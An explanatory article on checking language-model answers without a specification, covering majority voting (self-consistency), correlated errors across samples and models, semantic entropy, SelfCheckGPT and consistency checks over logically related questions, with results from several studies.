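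The first bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had written a specification. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and lean-zip used this number without checking it. If a 156-byte file gave the number as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program would crash trying to reserve enough memory. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the number with the file's actual size. The blog post compares this result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language. The study found no bugs in the verified optimization steps but some in the unverified part that reads the source code.

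The second fault was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum is too large for a 64-bit integer and wraps around to a small number, such as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and starts reading far more data into them. A more detailed specification of lean-zip would not have prevented this, because proofs about a Lean program assume that the runtime works.

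## Majority voting over repeated answers

Most questions people ask a language model come with no specification or formal statement to check an answer against. A simple check that works without one is to ask the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for models that write out their reasoning. Despite its name, self-consistency counts votes and doesn't look for contradictions as a solver does.

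### How the vote works

Self-consistency sampling has four steps:

1. Ask the model to reason step by step and then state a final answer.
2. Draw m samples at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

If a₁, …, aₘ are the final answers, the method returns the answer a that maximizes

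Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i ended in a, and 0 if it did not.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model must find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When the model picked the most likely token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sample instead calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Majority voting relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones.

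In terms of probability, the chance that a sample ends in a given answer is the sum over every line of reasoning r that leads there:

P(a | question) = Σᵣ P(r, a | question)

The single most likely line of reasoning may lead to one answer, such as 40, even though many less likely lines together make another answer, such as 25, more probable. A majority vote over repeated answers can find the more probable one.

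Wang and colleagues compared a majority vote over 40 sampled answers with a single answer at temperature zero. These are their results for PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time.

| Benchmark | One answer | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, general knowledge) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% |

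Majority voting used no answer key or second model, and the first five or ten sampled answers usually brought most of the gain in accuracy. It did not help when a model's answers were no better than guessing. On yes/no questions about coin flips, UL2-20B, a relatively small model, was right 50.4% of the time with one answer and 50.5% with a vote over forty.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed majority votes between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter has the same probability p of being right and that the voters' errors are independent. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right if p is above one half, and more likely to be wrong if p is below one half. When p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

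With five voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

The theorem behind this table requires a 60% chance of a correct answer on every question for 25 samples per question to give 85% accuracy. A language model that gets 60% of yes/no questions right won't necessarily reach 85% this way, because its chance of answering correctly varies a great deal from one question to another.

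### Why one model's samples behave differently

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions of two kinds. On 70% of them, each answer is right with probability 0.9. On the other 30%, which contain a trap, each answer is right with probability 0.2. A single answer is right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of the time.

| Samples | Vote right on ordinary questions | Vote right on trap questions | Vote right overall |
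|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 71.1% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 0.04% | 70.0% |

Voting makes the model almost perfect on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the traps. Its overall accuracy rises slightly, peaks at three samples, and then falls towards 70%, the share of questions the model usually answers correctly. Independent voters who were right 69% of the time on every question would reach 98% with 25 votes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Chen and others that found such a rise and fall in practice and attributed it to a mix of easy and hard questions.

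The program draws each sample separately, so on any one question the samples are independent. Across questions, however, their errors are correlated. In the example, 31% of all samples are wrong, but if one sample is wrong, a second sample for the same question is wrong 64% of the time, because a question that has produced one error is more likely to be a trap.

When a model gives the same wrong answer to a question about 80% of the time, drawing more samples doesn't reveal the error. The wrong answer gets about 80% of the votes whether there are 25 samples or 25,000, and repeating a vote of 25 will almost certainly produce the same result. A large vote therefore identifies the model's most common answer very reliably, whether or not that answer is correct.

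### How often a model agrees on a wrong answer

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course had collected from OpenAI's three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. The questions included GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its runs on this test. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs.

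Many of these errors recurred when other people asked the question in their own words. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave every participant who tried the question a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement. Ding notes that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make the model look worse than it is. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones get far more of these questions right.

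Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. Ding put the options of 48 questions in two new random orders. The majority vote went to the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. A model that favours the third option will keep answering "C" whatever that option contains. Shuffling the options between samples would spread these votes over different answers, so they would not form a false majority.

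Zhang and colleagues tested whether a simple preference for one wrong answer explains this kind of agreement. For each question in Ding's data, they used all runs but one to estimate how often the model gave the right answer and each wrong answer. They then simulated votes by drawing answers independently with these probabilities, and compared the agreement in the wrong simulated votes with that in the wrong votes of the omitted run.

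On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it reproduced only 59% to 78%. Letting the model's preferences vary from run to run more than accounted for the remaining agreement. Such variation is unsurprising because Ding's participants wrote their own prompts. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five newer open models and one fixed procedure, the simple simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement, so the samples behaved like independent draws from a probability distribution specific to each question.

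When a model favors a wrong answer to a question, the error is hard to detect from its samples, because they show little of the disagreement that could serve as a warning. Wang and colleagues suggested training models on data produced by self-consistency, but a model trained on its own majority answers would learn such errors along with the right answers.

### Polling five models on questions no program can check

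*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful on questions where no program can verify the answer. The study appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, but the figures here come from the preprint.

The researchers used five open models: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. They drew 25 samples per question from each model at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and also pooled all five models' samples into votes of 125. The preprint's abstract mentions five benchmarks, but its methods, results and tables cover four. BoolQ has factual questions, and Com2Sense has questions about whether a described situation makes sense. Another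 benchmark consists of 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The researchers wrote the questions for Predict-the-Future, which are about events after the models' training data ended.

They compared five ways of combining the answers:

- a plain majority vote
- the answer of the sample that reported the highest confidence
- a vote in which each sample counts in proportion to its confidence
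- a vote in which each sample counts in proportion to how popular the model expects its answer to be
- the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted

None of the five improved on a single sample consistently. The table gives the range across models for plain voting at temperature 1.0.

| Benchmark | Questions | One sample | Majority of 25 |
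|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 61–80% | 61–80% |
| Com2Sense (four models) | 100 | 52–76% | 28–77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, yes/no | 35 | 10–28% | 9–29% |
| Predict-the-Future | 100 | 49–53% | 45–54% |

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider forecasting the clearest test, because voting should do well there if it can recover knowledge that single samples don't show. All the methods performed at chance, but so did the single samples, and under Condorcet's theorem voting doesn't improve accuracy when each voter is right half the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence about these models' forecasts than about voting.

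On Humanity's Last Exam, the models did far worse than a coin flip. The exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, so it consists largely of questions on which models share errors. The result shows how badly majority voting can perform on such questions, but not how common such questions are elsewhere.

On Com2Sense, three of the four models were right in 52% to 65% of single samples but in only 28% to 41% of majority votes. With two possible answers, a drop that large requires the samples to split fairly evenly on many questions, so the majority answer should change fairly often between rounds of sampling. Yet it changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers' program extracted or counted the answers.

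On BoolQ, voting raised GPT-oss-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% and Qwen3-32B from 74.8% to 77.0%, and left the other three models unchanged. With 100 questions, each majority figure has a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real gain of three or four points. Wang and colleagues had found a gain of about that size on BoolQ, from 74.2% to 78.4%, with a model that reasoned before answering. Still, the study shows that 25 times the computation produced no large or dependable improvement in these models.

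### Wrong answers that different models share

If each model tends to repeat certain mistakes, and these differ between models, pooling votes from several models should help more than drawing further samples from one. How much it helps depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

Different models often give the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave several models 128 competition problems from MATH and drew 200 samples for each. On 53% of the problems that more than one model got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer. Chance can't explain this, because the problems are not multiple choice and allow countless wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and others, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

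The models need not come from the same company. Ding asked three of Anthropic's Claude models 46 GPQA questions and compared their majority answers with those of GPT-4.1. The "expected" column accounts for each model's general preference for certain answer letters.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
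| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The numbers are small, and the difference for Opus could be due to chance. Each model also gave the shared wrong answers consistently, with average agreement of at least 70% across its repeated answers. Ding suggests shared training data, common misconceptions and flawed questions as possible causes.

To test whether shared knowledge is the only cause, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used a task that required no knowledge. They showed the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. They measured how much more often two models agreed than their separate letter preferences would produce, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Some pairs reached 0.35. For two models that use all four letters equally often, that means choosing the same letter 51% of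 the time instead of 25%.

The strings contain no facts, so the models must share answering tendencies as well as learned information. For instance, they may favor a letter that appears in the string. It is unclear how much such tendencies affect answers to questions with real content, where learned information probably matters more.

### Weighting votes by confidence or by surprise

Wang and colleagues found that weighting each sampled solution by the probability the model had assigned to its text did not improve on equal votes. With equal votes, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K was 74.4%. Weighting by the product of the token probabilities, which favours short solutions, lowered it to 59.9%. Weighting by their geometric mean gave 74.1%. The weights made little difference in that case because the model had assigned very similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

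Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Weighting votes by these ratings raised GPT-oss-120B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80% to 84% but lowered Qwen3-32B's on Humanity's Last Exam from 25% to 17%. The ratings correlated almost as strongly with how many other samples agreed as with whether the answer was right, so such weights mostly strengthen the existing majority.

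The surprisingly popular rule, which Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, can overturn a majority. It asks each voter for an answer and for a prediction of how others will vote. The standard example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of others to agree. The remaining 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that Philadelphia is more famous, so they predict 80% for yes. The average prediction for yes is

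0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

Yes gets only 80%, less than predicted. No gets 20% when people predicted 8%, so the rule picks no, which is correct.

The rule needs a minority who know the answer and also know that most people don't. Repeated samples from one model contain no such minority, because they all come from the same training and the same information. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also used separate prompts to collect answers and predictions of the vote, so they could not link a right answer to a better prediction. The models predicted the vote quite well, and much better than they judged whether an answer was correct.

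The preprint's appendix reports large gains from the rule on Humanity's Last Exam, but the accompanying table shows a gain for only one of the five models, from 20% to 25%. The main text reports that doing the opposite of what the rule recommends gives 80% accuracy on this benchmark, and presents this as a sign that the rule tends to favor wrong answers. This is weak evidence against this rule in particular, because reversing a plain majority vote would also have scored between 71% and 91% on these questions.

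Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* reports a similar result on 871 code-review items that four language models judged. The surprisingly popular rule and several related rules were each about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority, but their estimates of how likely an answer was to be right had 21% to 32% less error. Liu attributes this to the rules' tendency to shrink extreme confidence, which happens to help when voters are overconfident.

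### Where voting does help

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of voting in mathematics to the existence of verifiers, such as proof checkers, that can filter out wrong answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues used no verifier. Oh and Lee (2026) also used none in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, which compared one answer with a vote over ten answers on six benchmarks. Voting helped all three of their models on all six. The table shows results for two of the models on four of the benchmarks.

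| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, one answer → vote | Llama-3.3-70B, one answer → vote |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 39.4% → 52.5% | 65.1% → 68.6% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 62.4% → 72.7% | 85.2% → 86.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions, four options) | 68.8% → 73.6% | 84.1% → 84.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57.2% → 63.0% | 73.9% → 75.0% |

Trivia questions have no proof checker either, yet the smaller model gained ten points on them.

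The number of possible wrong answers explains part of the difference. Let p be the chance that a sample gives the right answer, and w the chance that it gives the most common wrong one. With enough samples, the right answer wins if p is greater than w. On a yes/no question, all wrong samples give the same answer, so w = 1 − p and the right answer needs more than half the votes. On an open question, the wrong samples can be split among many answers, so the right one may need far fewer votes. Suppose a model finds the right number 40% of the time and gives each of ten wrong numbers 6% of the time. The right number then almost always wins a vote of 25. If the wrong samples all give the same number instead, the right number usually loses.

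This also explains why majority voting can fail in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the most frequent answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of MATH problems, depending on the model, and that on those problems a single wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of wrong samples. On AIME, wrong answers were more scattered, but some models were right so rarely that a wrong answer was still the most frequent on up to 76% of the problems.

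Whether the model reasons before answering also matters. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' prompts asked for just "YES" or "NO". If a model writes nothing before its answer, a large vote only finds the more probable of the two words, and a single answer at temperature zero does the same with far less computation. When the model reasons first, its samples can reach the same answer through different reasoning paths, and a vote can add up the probabilities of those paths. In Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step raised the accuracy of its majority answers on GPQA from 52% to 58%. It also reduced the share of wrong answers among those with at least 80% agreement from 39% to 28%.

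Majority voting can change the outcome only when the sampled answers differ. The larger Llama model gained an average of one percentage point from voting, compared with eight for the smaller one, probably because the larger model already gave its most common answer most of the time.

### Long documents

Voting can lower performance when a question is about a long text. Byerly and Khashabi (2026) found this in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, where they tested several models, tasks and versions of the method. The cause was position bias, a tendency to rely too much on certain parts of the text. The bias was worse with longer texts and smaller models, and changing the prompt format did not remove it.

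Suppose the clause that settles a question is in the middle of a long contract, and the model relies mainly on the first few pages. Most samples will give whatever answer those pages suggest. A single sample might occasionally take the clause into account, but the vote discards these correct answers, as it does on the trap questions. Splitting the contract into parts, or changing their order between samples, might help for the same reason as shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test.

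### Whether voting improves the reasoning

The vote compares only final answers, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out counts as much as a correct one. Wang and colleagues asked a model whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sample correctly answered no, because Albany, New York, is larger, but the populations it gave for the two cities were not quite right. Such errors are easiest to miss on yes/no questions, where even nonsensical reasoning has a fair chance of reaching the right answer.

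Voting can still improve the explanation that a user sees, if the system shows one of the winning samples. Suppose that 10 of 25 samples reach the right answer by correct reasoning, 5 reach it by faulty reasoning, and 10 give various wrong answers. The chance that a randomly chosen sample has correct reasoning rises from 40% among all 25 samples to 67% among the 15 winners, because the vote removes the samples with wrong answers. But if all the samples other than the 10 correctly reasoned ones instead agree on one wrong answer, that answer wins and the user doesn't see a correct explanation.

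Majority voting can't pick a winner among explanations, essays or programs, because no two samples will match word for word and every answer gets one vote. Oh and Lee's own method instead converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and chooses the response closest to the others. For the smaller Llama model, this raised the share of programming problems solved from 54% to 58%, and the share of truthful answers to open questions from 40% to 44%. For the larger one, it left the programming result unchanged at 82%. Because the method chooses the most typical response, it will probably choose a program with a bug if most of the programs contain that bug.

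## Disagreement between samples as a sign of error

A majority vote returns the most common answer whether it has nine votes out of ten or only three, even though disagreement between samples can be a sign of error. If a model gives ten incompatible answers to one question, at most one can be right, and a program can warn the user or decline to answer. The program can count numerical answers directly, but it has to group sentences by meaning first, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer.

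### Computing semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers are spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, presented the method in the journal *Nature*. Three of the four authors had published an earlier version in 2023. The steps are:

1. Draw several answers to the same question. The *Nature* study used ten, at temperature 1.
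2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If an entailment model finds that each implies the other, given the question, put the answer in that group. If no group fits, start a new one.
3. Work out the share pᵢ of the answers that each group i contains.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. Six of ten answers mean 1932, three mean 1923 and one means 1937. The entropy is

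−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different years would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers. If all ten answers are 1932, the entropy is 0 whether or not the bridge opened that year, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups of matching answers. For the same reason, a high value doesn't show which answer is right.

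Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length. The counting version above performed about as well and also works with commercial models that return only text.

The grouping step can separate answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

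### Results of the *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the background passages that come with some of these questions because the models made too few errors when given them.

The AUROC measures error detection here as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The reported scores are averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

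| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | the spread of meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | the model's own estimate that its answer is true, after seeing other samples and solved examples | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | the probabilities of the answers' exact wording | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | a classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was clearly the best of the four methods, and it needed no training on labelled answers. Still, its AUROC of 0.790 means that the wrong answer looks more certain in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

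The method does less well on some very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, drawing five samples per question. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. However, the error rate varied 37-fold between the three question types, so differences between the types may partly explain the reversal.

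Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to arbitrary errors, in which the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. They state that the method does not help when misconceptions in the training data or systematic failures of reasoning make a model consistently wrong. Their test counted these consistent errors as misses, so they regard the scores as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. They also infer from the scores that arbitrary errors made up a large part of these models' mistakes.

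Longer texts contain many claims, and two samples may differ only because one covers a person's family and the other her career. The researchers therefore had a model split each biography written by GPT-4 into single claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

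### SelfCheckGPT

A simpler method for long texts compares every sentence with fresh versions of the whole text. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write a passage about a person and then drew 20 more passages with the same prompt at temperature 1. In their most accurate version, ChatGPT reads one sentence of the original and one of the new passages, and judges whether the passage supports the sentence. The score of sentence i is

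S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ

where N is the number of new passages and xₙ is 0 if passage n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if ChatGPT gives no clear answer. A sentence that 17 of the 20 passages support scores 0.15. A high score marks a likely *hallucination*, the usual name for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

Manakul and colleagues labelled 1,908 sentences from 238 passages by hand and found that 73% contained an error. The table compares the average precision of five ways of scoring the sentences. For false sentences, this is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random flagging would score 73, because 73% of the sentences are false.

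| How the program compares a sentence with the samples | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answered from each sample | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| How seldom its rarest word occurs in the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| An entailment model's estimate that the sample contradicts it | 92.5 | 66.1 |
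| ChatGPT's judgement of whether the sample supports it | 93.4 | 67.1 |

Counting how often each word appears across the samples is a crude method, but it detects errors surprisingly well. If one passage gives a birthplace that none of the other 20 mention, the town's name is rare across the samples, and the birthplace is probably wrong.

The ChatGPT version takes a lot of computation, since a typical passage of eight sentences requires 160 judgements. It also treats an omission like a disagreement. If a true detail appears in only 2 of the 20 passages because the others cover different events, the sentence containing it may score 0.9. Asking a separate question about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Manakul and colleagues also note that one sentence can mix true and false information, which a single score per sentence can't show.

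The method works much less well on mathematics. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) applied several such checks to GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the AIME mathematics contest, comparing each solution with other samples for the same problem. Only the checks that prompted a language model for a judgement were clearly better than chance. About 86% of the solutions were wrong, so random flagging would have an average precision of about 86 for wrong solutions and 14 for right ones. The rare-word check scored 85.7 and 14.9, practically the same as chance, and an entailment model scored slightly higher, at 87.6 and 17.5. The language-model check using GPT-3.5 reached 95.7 and 57.0. The paper reports that the checks had trouble recognizing right solutions, but it is too generous in describing them as still good at detecting wrong ones, for which they mostly scored between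 85 and 96.

One likely reason is that comparing whole solutions is a poor way to compare mathematical answers. Two solutions can share nearly every step but end with different answers, or reach the same answer by unrelated methods.

### Errors that the samples repeat

Even with perfect grouping, a detector of this kind fails when every sample contains the same error. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the wrong answers, all ten runs produced identical text. These answers have an entropy of 0, so no threshold can reject them without also rejecting every right answer on which the samples fully agree. The share of undetectable errors is probably higher, because the count leaves out wrong answers that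 the model repeated in different words.

In long texts, one error can make the next harder to detect because a model builds on what it has already written. If a biography names the wrong university, the model may go on to describe the person's studies there with little uncertainty. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using a Claude model with web search to label the claims.

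Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the false claim that began the series. In the largest of the four models, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also far more of these later errors than first errors (10,900 compared with 2,858). A detector might therefore flag the first error in a series and miss most of the others. How many it would miss also depends on the entropy of true claims at the same points in the text, which the comparison does not include. Chakrabarti expects SelfCheckGPT to have the same weakness but did not test it. SelfCheckGPT may be less affected because it samples whole new passages, which might not contain the first error.

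Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) show in *HACK* that a model can repeat an error even when it has learned the right answer. They asked a model each question six times in a plain format and kept the questions it answered correctly every time. When they then changed the prompt in harmless ways, such as adding an instruction to be accurate, the models got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

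Many of these errors came with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways and set each threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the errors on questions that the model could answer, between 9% and 43% counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. With semantic entropy, the range was 15% to 31% for the three models trained to follow instructions. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters made mistakes with about as much certainty as one with 9 billion.

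Confident errors recurred on the same questions under different prompts much more often than chance would predict, so they aren't just random exceptions to a general link between certainty and accuracy.

All these measurements come from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and the percentages may be quite different for current systems.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues call the arbitrary errors that their method targets "confabulations". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the same word for errors that persist however one asks the question, and they call an error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so readers can't tell which meaning of "confabulation" is intended from the author names.

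The two uses are close to opposites, but they overlap when a model keeps giving different wrong answers.

| Answers to repeated and reworded questions | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| sometimes right, sometimes wrong | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| a different wrong answer each time | confabulation | confabulation |
| the same wrong answer each time | systematic error | confabulation |

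The claim that semantic entropy "detects confabulations" is therefore reasonable as the *Nature* study uses the word, but it would be false for the errors in the last row as Kim and colleagues use it.

Kim and colleagues retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using two models and questions with short factual answers. Seven of the methods use a measure of uncertainty to detect errors. At first, these seven missed persistent errors about as often as other errors, at 34% and 36% on average.

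The difference appeared when the researchers also counted responses to an instruction that allowed the models to say "I don't know". On most questions with persistent errors, the models then expressed uncertainty at least once, and the researchers moved these questions to a separate category. The remaining persistent errors made up 4% of all wrong answers, down from 36%, but the detectors missed 50.4% of them on average, with large differences between detectors. Letting a model express uncertainty thus removes many of the errors that a detector could have caught and leaves a small group that is harder to detect.

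### Making repeated errors easier to detect

Raising the temperature makes samples disagree more often, whether the model's favoured answer is right or wrong. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one answer with a probability of 99% and another with 1%. Ten samples then all agree 90% of the time. At temperature 2 the probabilities become 91% and 9%, and all ten agree only 38% of the time. To make disagreement a better sign of error, a method has to increase the variation more for wrong answers than for right ones.

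Li and colleagues tried to achieve this by training. In one version, the model learns from several differently worded correct answers to each question. In the other, it learns through direct preference optimization to prefer a varied list of correct answers to a repetitive one. They expected the added variety to change only the wording when the model knew the answer well, but to change the meaning too when it was guessing. The table below shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns of figures give the AUROC of semantic entropy, and the last gives the share of trivia questions it answered correctly.

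| Training | Trivia | SQuAD | Google searches | Trivia answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.778 | 0.705 | 0.676 | 69.3% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 0.775 | 0.720 | 0.745 | 55.5% |
| several wordings per answer | 0.807 | 0.749 | 0.711 | 60.8% |
| preference for varied lists | 0.816 | 0.759 | 0.746 | 69.5% |

Training on several wordings improved detection on all three sets, but the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly. On the Google searches, ordinary fine-tuning helped more, so variety can't be the only cause of the improvement there. The preference method looks like the better choice for this model because it improved detection on every set without reducing accuracy. Its results were less consistent on Mistral, where detection on SQuAD got slightly worse.

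Li and colleagues also report error rates for the version with several wordings, with the threshold set so that the check accepted 80% of right answers. After training, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on the Google searches and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. If 30% of answers were right, which is about these models' accuracy on the Google searches, the chance that an accepted answer is right would rise from 50% to 64%, so about one accepted answer in three would still be wrong.

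Li and colleagues also found that the trained model's semantic entropy helped predict errors in the original model's answers. A developer could therefore leave the original model unchanged and use the trained copy only to check its answers. This avoids the loss of accuracy but requires running two models.

Another approach uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognize errors from the model's internal activity while it answers. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, probes caught more of the confident errors than certainty-based methods did, and adding more such errors to the training examples helped further. Kim and colleagues likewise found that, among uncertainty-based detectors, those using internal signals did best on persistent errors.

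This is compatible with the *Nature* study, where the classifier trained on internal activity scored well below semantic entropy. That study measured detection across all errors, many of which were arbitrary and therefore showed up as disagreement between samples. Its classifier also did worse on questions from a different dataset than its training examples. Probes also need labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which many commercial services don't provide.

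Changing the question may be easier than training a probe. In Kim and colleagues' tests, at least one change of wording, instruction or sampling setting produced a right answer in 62% of the cases where the original answer was wrong.

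## Checking answers to logically related questions

A model that always gives the same wrong answer to one question may contradict itself when asked a logically related one. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues describe such a case in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022). A question-answering model said that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but answered no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. At least one of these answers must be wrong, and a checker can detect this without knowing any facts about sparrows.

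### Relations that need no answer key

If a model gives a probability for each answer, the rules of probability determine which answers to related questions are consistent with each other. In the table, P(A) is the probability that the model gives for statement A. The examples are forecasts about a mayor.

| Relation | What must hold | Forecasts that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 70% that she wins the next election, 50% that she doesn't |
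| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A′) if A and A′ mean the same | 70% that she "wins re-election", 55% that she "is elected again" |
| Implication | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 70% that she wins, 60% that she runs |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 70% that she wins, 80% that most people vote, 40% for both |
| Conditional probability | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 70% that she wins, 50% that she raises taxes if she wins, 50% for both |

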